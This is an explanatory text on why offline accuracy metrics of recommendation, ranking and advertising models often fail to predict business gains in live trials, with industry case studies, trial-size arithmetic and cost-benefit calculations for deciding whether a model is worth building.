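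For classifiers, the offline score was the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For models that rank options, it was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on.

According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, the correlation between offline gains and business gains was −0.1 in comparisons covering 23 classifiers and rankers. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

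With only 23 comparisons, the standard formula gives a 90% interval for the correlation from about −0.44 to 0.26. This rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. Trials also measure business gains with random error, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If this error caused half the variation in the measured gains, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.25.

The result concerns improvements to models that already worked, not whether models are useful. A summary of *150 successful machine learning models* reports that Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

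Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations for the missing correlation:

- **Saturation.** There may be little value left to gain. Once a model finds a suitable hotel for nearly everyone who intends to book, better predictions can't produce many more bookings.
- **Too little disagreement.** A new model can affect only the visitors to whom it shows something different. Suppose the current model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new mistakes in 5% of cases. The two then differ in about 15% of cases, and the trial has to detect the gain among those visitors.
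- **Over-optimising a proxy.** One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked, presumably to compare them, but the number of choices overwhelmed them and fewer booked.
- **Discomfort.** Very accurate predictions can unsettle people.

Only some of these explanations involve a gap between objectives. In the similar hotels example, the proxy target failed in the same way as medical spending did, because the model got better at producing clicks while the company wanted bookings. The explanation based on disagreement is partly about measurement, because the new model may be better even though the trial has too few affected visitors to show it. The correlation can't show how much each explanation contributes.

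A slow model can also lose bookings even if its predictions are better. When Booking.com deliberately added delays, a response time about 30% longer reduced the share of visitors who booked by about 0.5%. The offline score doesn't include this effect. Booking.com can measure it with three groups of visitors: one for whom the model doesn't run, one for whom it runs but the website ignores its output, and one for whom the website uses the output. The difference in bookings between the first two groups is the effect of the delay.

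### Amazon's pairs of ranking models

A larger study of product search was much more favourable to offline scores. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models at Amazon to see how often the model that scored better on an offline metric also did better with real customers.

The study used interleaving to measure performance with customers. In interleaving, the search engine merges two models' rankings into a single list and uses customers' responses to compare the models. This needs far fewer customers than an A/B test, which shows each customer only one model's results, because every customer helps to compare both models. The business measure was the number of units customers bought, and the data covered billions of searches. The difference between the models was statistically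 significant in 101 of the 114 pairs of models.

To calculate the offline scores, the researchers replayed about two million real searches and computed 36 metrics. The most successful family was NDCG, which gives a purchased product more credit the higher it appears in the list. First place gets a credit of 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29. NDCG then divides the total by the credit for the best possible order. The simpler alternative gives equal credit for every place in the top ten.

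| Offline metric, applied to the top ten results | Picked the better model, all 114 pairs | Picked the better model, 101 significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, using whether the customer bought the product | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Equal credit, using whether the customer bought the product | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| NDCG, using estimated purchase probability | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| Equal credit, using estimated purchase probability | 71.1% | 74.3% |

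The choice of label mattered far more than the choice of formula. Estimated purchase probability is the number of purchases divided by the number of times customers saw the product, with a correction for its position in the list. Scoring models with this label led to the wrong choice of model about a quarter of the time, even though the label seems more careful than a single purchase. One possible reason is that errors in the estimates favour particular products, whereas recorded purchases are close to what the business measure counts.

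Wang and colleagues also checked how consistently each metric separated models. The metrics based on purchase probability showed significant differences in about 99% of model pairs, slightly more than those based on purchases. A metric can therefore give clear, repeatable results that are often wrong.

Amazon's and Booking.com's results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted only whether the metric picked the right model, while a correlation also depends on the size of the gains. Suppose every model with a better offline score also increases sales, but the size of the increase is unrelated to the size of the offline gain. The offline metric would then pick the right model every time, even though the correlation between offline gains and sales gains would be zero.

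Amazon's offline labels were also closer to the business measure than those of many Booking.com models. Those models predicted things such as whether a traveller's dates were flexible, and the website then had to use the prediction in a way that led to a booking.

The 97% figure also has limits. Wang and colleagues compared the metrics only with each other, and a simple rule such as always preferring the newer model might also have been right most of the time. Interleaving shows which model's products customers prefer in a mixed list, but it doesn't measure how many more products Amazon would sell by switching models. If customers buy one phone charger either way, the better model may win the comparison without adding a sale, so a company still needs an A/B test to measure the gain in dollars.

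### Choosing one model from several

Picking the best of several models is harder than choosing between two. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, ran five recommendation models on each of five live services, including a pet store and a video streaming service. They measured how often users clicked on a recommended item within ten minutes.

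Of five recommendation models, the one with the best score on a common offline metric also had the highest click rate only 12.86% of the time. Choosing a model at random would succeed 20% of the time. The success rate rose to 34.29% with a metric that tested the models on each user's latest action instead of a random one, and gave less credit for recommending popular items, which users may click on because they see them often.

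These percentages look more precise than they are. They are consistent with 9 and 24 successes out of 70, from 14 list lengths on each of the same five services. The researchers also picked the better metric after seeing which settings worked. The study is good evidence that a standard offline score can fail to identify the best model, but weaker evidence that the new metric would work as well elsewhere.

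An offline score may still help to remove weak options. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) tested 50 marketing messages. The message that the offline model ranked first came 43rd when sent to real people. But the model's top 30 included five of the six messages that beat the best human-written one, and 16 of the 22 that beat the average human-written one. Thirty messages picked at random would include, on average, 3.6 of the first group and 13.2 of the second, so the model seems to have helped, though the advantage is small enough to be luck. Testing only the model's top ten would have missed all the AI-refined messages that beat the best human-written one.

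Some offline scores mislead because they compare options the model never has to choose between. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) studies AI agents that operate phone apps by scoring several possible actions and taking the one with the highest score. One version had a slightly higher AUC than another but completed fewer tasks. AUC compares good actions in one situation with bad actions in every other situation, while the agent only chooses among the actions available at the time. NDCG avoids this problem because engineers calculate it separately for each search.

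### Pinterest's advertising models

In February 2026, Pinterest's engineers described a new model that made large gains in offline tests but none online. The model predicts whether someone who sees an advertisement will then do what the advertiser wants, such as buy a product. It makes a shortlist of advertisements, which a slower model and then an auction narrow down further.

According to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap*, a new model reduced an offline measure of error by 20% to 45%, but in A/B tests the cost per acquisition, the amount advertisers pay for each purchase or similar action, stayed the same or rose slightly. The engineers listed possible causes of this mismatch and asked whether each could explain it alone.

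| Possible cause | How Pinterest checked it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty offline evaluation | Recalculated the scores on three sources of data and at every level of predicted probability | Could not explain the difference; the new model was still better |
| Too little traffic for the new model | Raised its share of traffic from about 20% to about 70% | Could not explain the difference; its probabilities stayed too high |
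| Slow responses or failures | Compared response times and success rates | Could not explain the difference; the new model was no worse |
| Missing inputs | Compared the inputs used in training with those in the live system | Serving fault |
| Mismatched versions | Fixed the version of one half of the model and varied the other | Serving fault, more serious for complex models |
| Limits in the rest of the system | Checked how many auction winners came from the model's shortlist | Gap between objectives |
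| Cost per acquisition depends on more than predictions | Replayed past decisions | Gap between objectives |

The live system did not supply some inputs that the model had learned to rely on in training, including how often people had visited an advertiser's website in the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. When the engineers added the missing inputs, the model's loss on live traffic improved.

The mismatch occurred because the model has two halves, one that describes the user and one that describes the advertisement. Offline, both halves always came from the same version. In the live system, rebuilding the index of advertisements could take days, so the system might pair a user description from the new version with an advertisement description from an older one.

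Engineers can fix these two faults without changing the loss function or the business measure. The last two causes in the table would remain even if the live system worked perfectly. Several new models had strong offline gains, but only one or two brought clear online gains. Those models shortlisted more of the advertisements that later stages would select. The other models also made better predictions, but these did not change enough of the final choices.

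The cost per acquisition can also stay flat while the advertiser benefits. Suppose an advertiser pays $1,000 for 50 purchases, and a better model leads to 55 purchases for $1,100. The advertiser has sold more, but the cost is $20 per purchase in both cases. Cost per acquisition also depends on bids, budgets and the auction, which the prediction error doesn't include.

Pinterest did not publish how much of the difference came from serving faults and how much from gaps between objectives. At the delivery company DoorDash, a serving fault was the main problem. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) reports a gap of 4.3% between a new model's online and offline AUC. The engineers scored the model for the same month with two versions of its inputs. Its AUC was 2.45% above the baseline with inputs reconstructed afterwards from stored data,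 but 1.80% below it with the inputs the live system had recorded. This difference of 4.25 points accounts for almost the whole gap, which later work reduced to 0.76%.

### What to measure before a trial

DoorDash's comparison is worth making before a trial as well as after one. Engineers can run the new model on live inputs without showing its output to anyone, record its predictions, and calculate the loss once the outcomes are known. If the loss is much worse than it was offline, they should look for missing inputs or old versions before using any of the company's traffic for a trial.

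The same records show how often the new model would change what users see. If it would change almost nothing, even a perfect trial is unlikely to find a gain. In advertising, the records can also show a shift from one kind of advertisement to another. *Impression Share Prediction* (2026) proposes forecasting this shift before a trial, because the usual accuracy scores do not measure it. Pinterest saw such a shift in its A/B tests after offline results had given no sign of it.

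A company can learn from past trials how large an offline gain has to be to matter. Airbnb's *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) treats an offline NDCG gain of 0.3% as large enough to expect a significant gain in bookings. A company without a record of such trials can create one. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) describe how the retailer OTTO served several groups of users with a single model, using different settings for each group. Each setting did better on some offline metrics and worse on others, so the company could see which metrics went with more clicks, a higher rate of purchases after a click, and more units sold.

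### How large a trial must be

The size of a trial depends mainly on the smallest gain that the company needs to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as booking, a common rule is

users in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of users who book now and d is the change in that share. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of d at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula divides by d², detecting a gain one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many users.

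| Gain to detect, if 5% of visitors book now | Visitors needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% more bookings | 30,000 |
| 2% more bookings | 760,000 |
| 0.2% more bookings | 76 million |

The last row is not an extreme case. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes a 0.2% improvement in the number of guests who book and don't cancel as very significant and difficult to achieve.

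The smallest gain worth detecting is the one that covers the new model's extra cost. Suppose a hotel website has 10 million visitors a year, 5% of them book, and each booking earns $20. If a new model costs $50,000 more a year to run, it needs to bring in 2,500 extra bookings a year to break even, a 0.5% increase. The formula gives a trial size of about 24 million visitors in total, which would take almost two and a half years to reach.

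The website can shorten the trial by counting only visitors for whom the two models would show different results. If those are 15% of visitors, the same 2,500 extra bookings are a 3.3% gain among them. The trial then needs about 550,000 affected visitors, which the website receives in about four and a half months. The website has to run both models for every visitor to know whom to count.

The formula assumes that the groups do not affect each other. This assumption can fail in advertising, where both groups may draw on the same budgets. If the new model spends an advertiser's money early in the day, the current model has less to spend and looks worse than it is. Pinterest's trials avoid this problem by giving each group its own share of every budget.

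### What a null result means

When a trial finds no significant difference between models, the company should compare the range of gains consistent with the data to the gain it needs, because such a result does not show that the models are equally good.

If the hotel website stops after one week, its 95% interval will be the measured gain plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points. The website needs a gain of only 0.5%, so it can learn almost nothing from a null result after a week. After the full four and a half months, the margin shrinks to about 0.35 points. If the measured gain is then zero, the website can be fairly confident that the new model won't pay for itself. If the measured gain is 0.3%, the interval runs from about −0.05% to 0.65%, which includes both a small loss and a profit. The best estimate is still below 0.5%, so the website should keep the current model unless a longer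 trial is cheap.

When a large trial rules out a useful gain, the model's loss on live traffic helps to explain why. If the live loss did not improve, the offline gain did not carry over to live traffic, and the engineers should look for a serving fault or a change in the users. If the live loss improved but bookings did not, the model has improved on what its loss function measures without benefiting the company. Further training on the same loss is then unlikely to help, and the engineers should look at the label, the decision rule and the rest of the system.

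As with replayed searches, the best of many models may have come first by luck. If a company runs trials of 20 new models that are no better than the current one, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better, so the company should repeat the trial for the winner.

### When a randomised trial is impossible

Some companies have too few users for a trial, and some mistakes are too dangerous to risk. If the current system makes some of its choices at random, engineers can use its records instead. Suppose a news website showed each of a million visitors one of ten articles, chosen at random. For about 100,000 of them, a new model would have chosen the article they were shown. The click rate among those visitors is a fair estimate of the new model's click rate, because they are a random sample of the million.

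*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) compared estimates from stored data with live click rates and found a strong linear correlation. The ratio between the two changed unpredictably from day to day, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Such estimates are therefore better for choosing between models than for forecasting revenue. Kasalický and colleagues note that the method also works poorly for whole lists. If the website had shown all ten articles in a random order, the new model's order would have matched the one shown only about once in 3.6 million visits.

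Most systems do not choose at random, so their records contain few examples of options that the old model ranked low. *Beyond IPS* (2026) estimates the value of a new advertising model from such records. It shows that, with enough data, the remaining error comes from advertisements that the old system rarely or never showed. Engineers can therefore rely on the estimate if the new model mostly chooses among advertisements that the old one also showed. Otherwise, they need a live trial, perhaps a small one limited to the advertisements that the old one did not show.

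Engineers can also simulate the rest of the system. Yi and colleagues reran Bing's advertising auctions with a new model's predictions and estimated clicks from past behaviour. This catches errors that AUC misses. Suppose an auction ranks advertisements by the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. One advertisement has a bid of $1 and a click rate of 5%, so it scores 0.05. Another has a bid of $10 and a click rate of 0.1%, so it scores 0.01. If the model predicts 1% for the second advertisement, its score rises to 0.10 and it wins, although hardly anyone clicks on it. An error of the same size on the first advertisement, a prediction of 5.9%, would not change the ranking. Because the simulation depends on past behaviour, it is least reliable for advertisements with no history.

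A hospital may be unable to give two patients on the same ward different care, but it can introduce a model to its wards in random order and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. This design needs more patients than a trial that randomizes individual patients, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other.

The invented laboratory has an easier task. It can test the top 100 candidates from the model and the top 100 from its chemists, and count how many in each list are good. Random assignment is unnecessary because a material is equally good whichever list it came from, and a candidate on both lists needs only one test.

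## Deciding whether the model is worth building

A replayed search or a live trial shows how much a model improves results. Whether the improvement is worth paying for also depends on what the project spends to get it, and on what it would earn without the model. A model's usefulness is therefore a difference:

advantage of the model = net value with the model − net value under the best alternative

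Net value includes all six terms of the project objective, including the fixed costs of data and building, which are mostly left out of the laboratory examples. The best alternative is the most profitable option for the project if nobody builds the model.

With its better model, the invented laboratory has a hit rate of 15% and earns $400,000 after paying for 200 tests. If the model's labels and engineering cost $250,000, the laboratory keeps $150,000. The laboratory also employs a chemist who can choose 200 candidates from experience with a hit rate of 8%. Those candidates would include 16 good materials worth $320,000, leaving $120,000 after paying for the tests, with no need for new labels or software.

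| What the laboratory would do without the model | Net value | Advantage of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test 200 candidates at random | −$160,000 | $310,000 |
| Test nothing | $0 | $150,000 |
| Test the chemist's 200 choices | $120,000 | $30,000 |

The model's advantage over the chemist is $30,000, but an engineer who compared the model with random testing would report an advantage ten times as large. The chemist comes out ahead if the engineering runs more than 12% over its $250,000 budget, or if the model finds 28 good materials instead of 30. Even if both hit rates are right, chance variation in the tests would put the chemist ahead about 40% of the time.

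The $120,000 also applies only if the laboratory can't run more than 200 tests, perhaps because its equipment is fully booked. If money is the only limit, the $250,000 could pay to test 250 more of the chemist's choices. These would probably be weaker than the first 200, but a hit rate of 5.6% among them would be enough to match the model.

### Using the model again

Fixed costs weigh less when a project uses the same model several times. Write N for the number of campaigns, G for the gain from one campaign's tests with the model, A for the gain with the best alternative, and F for the model's fixed costs. If the alternative has no fixed costs of its own, then

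advantage of the model = N × (G − A) − F

For the laboratory, G − A is $280,000, so a second similar campaign raises the model's advantage from $30,000 to $310,000. Over the two campaigns, the model nets $550,000 and the chemist $240,000. The engineers could then spend more than twice their budget before the chemist came out ahead. A second campaign therefore turns a weak case for the model into a strong one, provided the manager is sure it will happen.

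The calculation assumes that the second campaign has a fresh collection of candidates with the same share of good ones, that both hit rates stay the same, that the model needs no new labels or maintenance, and that good materials keep their price. The model's hit rate is probably the least certain to hold, because the new candidates may differ from those it was trained on. If that rate falls to 10% in the second campaign, the model is still $110,000 ahead overall. If it falls below 8%, the laboratory should go back to the chemist, which leaves only the $30,000 gain from the first campaign.

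### The Netflix Prize

Netflix paid for a large gain in accuracy but chose not to use all of it. In October 2006 the company, which then mainly rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million of its customers' film ratings, from one to five stars. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict other ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) gives Cinematch's error as 0.9525 stars, so the target was 0.8572.

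A team called BellKor won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007 for an improvement of 8.43%. It had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms. According to Xavier Amatriain of Netflix, in *Big & Personal*, the company examined the two strongest:

- Matrix factorisation describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts the rating from how well the lists match. Its error was 0.8914.
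- A restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, had an error of 0.8990.

A simple blend of the two algorithms had an error of 0.88, about three quarters of the way from Cinematch's error to the one that eventually won. Netflix still had to adapt both algorithms, because they were built for 100 million ratings and the company had more than 5 billion. They also could not incorporate new ratings as customers added them. The engineers solved these problems and put both algorithms to use.

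The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, submitted in July 2009, blended hundreds of models and had an error of 0.8567 stars. The same person may give the same film three stars one week and four the next, and Feuerverger and colleagues think a 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could achieve with this data. The last quarter of the gain, about 0.02 stars, therefore took far more models than the first three quarters.

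Netflix tested some of the new methods offline and decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", according to the Netflix blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*. It weighed the work of installing and maintaining hundreds of models against the value of about 0.02 stars of accuracy. The $1 million prize was not a factor, because Netflix owed it whether or not it used the winning entry.

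A separate reason was that Netflix had begun streaming films in 2007. Customers ordering DVDs chose carefully because a disc took days to arrive, and a rating was often the only sign that anyone had watched it. Streaming customers could try several films in one evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking, having considered 10 to 20 titles. Netflix now wanted those titles to include something the member would watch, and a predicted rating was only one of many clues to what that might be. It later abolished star ratings, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

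The engineering effort and the move to streaming affected different terms of the project objective. The effort added to the cost of building and running the winning blend, while streaming lowered the value of accurate ratings, and neither effect depended on the other. Netflix has not published a figure for either, so we can't tell whether the blend would have paid for itself if the company had only rented DVDs.

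The prize as a whole looks like a better bargain than its final entry. Amatriain writes that the two algorithms from 2007 were still in use in 2013, and that improving a recommendation algorithm can be worth millions of dollars. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt confirm that in 2015 Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings. The company paid $1.1 million in prizes, including two progress prizes, and nothing for the work of the losing teams. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* quotes its chief executive, Reed Hastings, as saying that it was getting "Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". Hastings was not a neutral judge, and the prize money leaves out both the wages of the Netflix engineers who adapted the algorithms and the risk to customers' privacy. Researchers showed that it might be possible to identify some customers from the released ratings, and Netflix cancelled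 a planned second contest because it feared legal trouble.

### Which visual tasks are worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison across the American economy, asking which visual tasks businesses could do more cheaply with a computer than with people. They identified 414 visual tasks outside farming, from checking ingredients to reading medical scans, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system with the same accuracy. Because the system and the worker would do the job equally well, the comparison depends only on cost.

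The cost of the system is the sum of four parts over an assumed life of five years:

- engineering, which is $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it
- labelled data, which costs more the higher the required accuracy
- computing for training, including regular retraining
- computing for use

The cost of staff is their pay and benefits multiplied by the share of their time the task takes. In both sums, later years are discounted at 5% a year.

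Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did this perfectly would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. The table shows how many bakers it would take to cover the engineering costs alone, counting only wages. It includes a "bare-bones" version of the system with a small engineering team and free data and computing.

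| | Full system | Bare-bones system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Engineering cost over five years, discounted | $2.87 million | $0.72 million |
| Saving needed per year to cover it | $631,000 | $159,000 |
| Bakers needed | about 220 | about 55 |
| Share of all pay for visual tasks that is worth automating | 23% | 49% |

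The last row is the study's main result. At the prices of the time, businesses would have saved money by automating tasks that accounted for 23% of the pay for visual work. Computers might have been able to do the tasks behind the other 77%, but only at a loss. Even the bare-bones system would have been too expensive for about half of the work, because most firms have too few people doing any one task.

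Sharing a system between firms changes the result much more than making it cheaper does. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88% of the pay would be worth automating, because each extra firm that uses the system adds savings without adding much to the cost of building it. But Svanberg and colleagues doubt that sharing will happen quickly. Someone has to persuade thousands of firms to buy the system, the firms may not want to share their data, and a system that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find tumours on ultrasound scans.

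The estimates are rough. The study takes its engineering costs from a single project, which forecast a series of numbers and did not involve images, and applies them to every task. About 40% of the tasks need an accuracy above 95%, which is higher than any in the data behind the cost formula. But the main result is fairly stable. When the researchers changed one cost assumption at a time, the share worth automating never rose above 33%.

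Some of the same researchers have since dropped the requirement that a system match a worker's accuracy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) also covers firms that buy a less accurate system and keep people for the cases it leaves uncertain. This is often the cheapest choice, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, the researchers estimate that a small system can replace 80% of the labour. Replacing 91% takes four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large.

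Suppose a factory spends $500,000 a year on inspectors. A small inspection system that costs $150,000 a year saves $400,000 in wages, leaving the factory $250,000 better off. A larger, more accurate system saves $455,000 in wages but costs $350,000, so the factory gains only $105,000, less than half of what it gains from the small system.

Li and colleagues find that if each firm builds its own systems, it would be profitable to automate work that earns 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because the savings are concentrated in a few very large ones. The 10.8% share rises to 96.7% if the firms in each industry group share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares one.

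The newer study uses a different formula for accuracy and counts only the part of each task that the computer takes over, so the fall from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. The study also doesn't measure how much cheaper building has become, because it uses a survey from late 2023 and the earlier study's costs for engineers, data and computing.

### Has building become cheaper?

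Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if the cost of a system halved every year, visual tasks accounting for half of the pay for such work would be worth automating by 2026. If the cost fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. The actual rate depends largely on pretrained models and coding agents.

A pretrained model has learned from a large general collection of data, so a firm needs fewer examples of its own. The 23% figure is already based on engineers starting from a pretrained model. The bare-bones system is closer to a case where that model needs almost no further work, and its 49% figure was calculated rather than measured from what firms have achieved.

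Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, could reduce engineering costs. Early studies of their effect on programming in general had conflicting results. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers at three large companies, in which AI assistants raised productivity by 26% on average, mostly among junior staff. It also cites a trial in which experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

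The second result comes from a trial of early 2025 tools and is out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, has tried to repeat it with newer tools. It considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones who gain most, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

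Faster coding does not reduce a project's cost by the same proportion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to show that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but that firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was review, as colleagues took longer to check each change, wrote more comments and sent more work back. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of software built by agents, notes that productivity studies leave out the tools' fees, the effort of checking their suggestions and the long-term cost of maintaining the code.

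This evidence is hard to turn into a single discount for a project's budget. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

A machine-learning project also has costs that coding agents can't remove. Suppose $150,000 of the laboratory's fixed costs are for labels and $100,000 are for engineering. If agents halve the engineering cost, the model's advantage over the chemist in a single campaign rises from $30,000 to $80,000. If they eliminate the engineering cost, the advantage rises to $130,000, but the laboratory still pays $150,000 for labels.

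A cheaper way to build a model can also produce a better alternative to an expensive one. Suppose an engineer spends $20,000 adapting a free pretrained model with the laboratory's existing test results, and the adapted model reaches a hit rate of 12%.

| Campaigns | Chemist (8%) | Cheap model (12%) | Expensive model (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $260,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $240,000 | $540,000 | $550,000 |
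| 3 | $360,000 | $820,000 | $950,000 |

For one campaign, the expensive model still beats the chemist but is $110,000 worse than the best alternative. For two campaigns, the models are almost equal, and from the third onwards the extra accuracy clearly pays for itself.

Building more models does not mean more people benefit from them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that more new applications had appeared in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use.

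### Useless accurate models and useful inaccurate ones

Prediction error affects N × (G − A) − F only through G, the gain from acting on the predictions, and even a perfect model can have no advantage. If the law requires a drug maker to test every batch, a model that predicts exactly which batches will fail saves no tests, so G equals A. The bakery's camera would make G larger than A, but one small bakery would use it too little to cover its cost. Several of Booking.com's improved models may have had the same problem as the drug maker's model, since visitors were already finding suitable hotels.

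An inaccurate model is most useful when its mistakes cost little, its successes are valuable and the alternative is poor. The laboratory's better model makes money even though 85% of the candidates it recommends fail, because one good material pays for 20 tests. If the laboratory had no chemist, even a model with a hit rate of 8% would be worth building for one campaign if it cost less than $120,000.

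The answer can change when mistakes become more expensive. Suppose each failed candidate also does $3,000 of damage to the testing equipment. The better model's 170 failures would then cost an extra $510,000, and the chemist's 184 failures an extra $552,000. The model would still beat the chemist, but both would lose money, and the best choice would be to test nothing.

### Projects that buy knowledge

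A manager may object that this arithmetic leaves out some benefits of a first project. The team learns whether prediction works, cleans up its data and gains experience, all of which help later projects even if the first one loses money. Netflix's $50,000 progress prize worked partly in this way, because the company learned which two of 107 algorithms were worth adapting.

The objection is sound, and the manager can add the value of information to the calculation. Suppose the laboratory thinks its model is equally likely to have a hit rate of 15% or 8%, and the chemist's hit rate is also 8%. With two campaigns ahead, building the model gains $310,000 in the first case and loses $250,000 in the second, for an average gain of $30,000.

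Suppose a $40,000 pilot project would show in advance which case is true. The laboratory builds the model only if the pilot succeeds, so it gains $270,000 half the time and loses $40,000 the other half. The average advantage rises to $115,000, even though the pilot earns nothing. With only one campaign ahead, the same knowledge is worth $15,000 on average, which is less than the pilot costs, so the laboratory should skip the pilot and rely on the chemist.

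Real pilots give less certain answers. If the pilot tests 50 of a trial model's picks and the laboratory goes ahead when at least six are good, the laboratory will make the wrong decision about one time in five. The average advantage over two campaigns is then about $55,000, still better than building the model without a pilot. The laboratory should write down the threshold of six before the tests begin, because a team that has spent months on a model can easily persuade itself that four good picks are promising.
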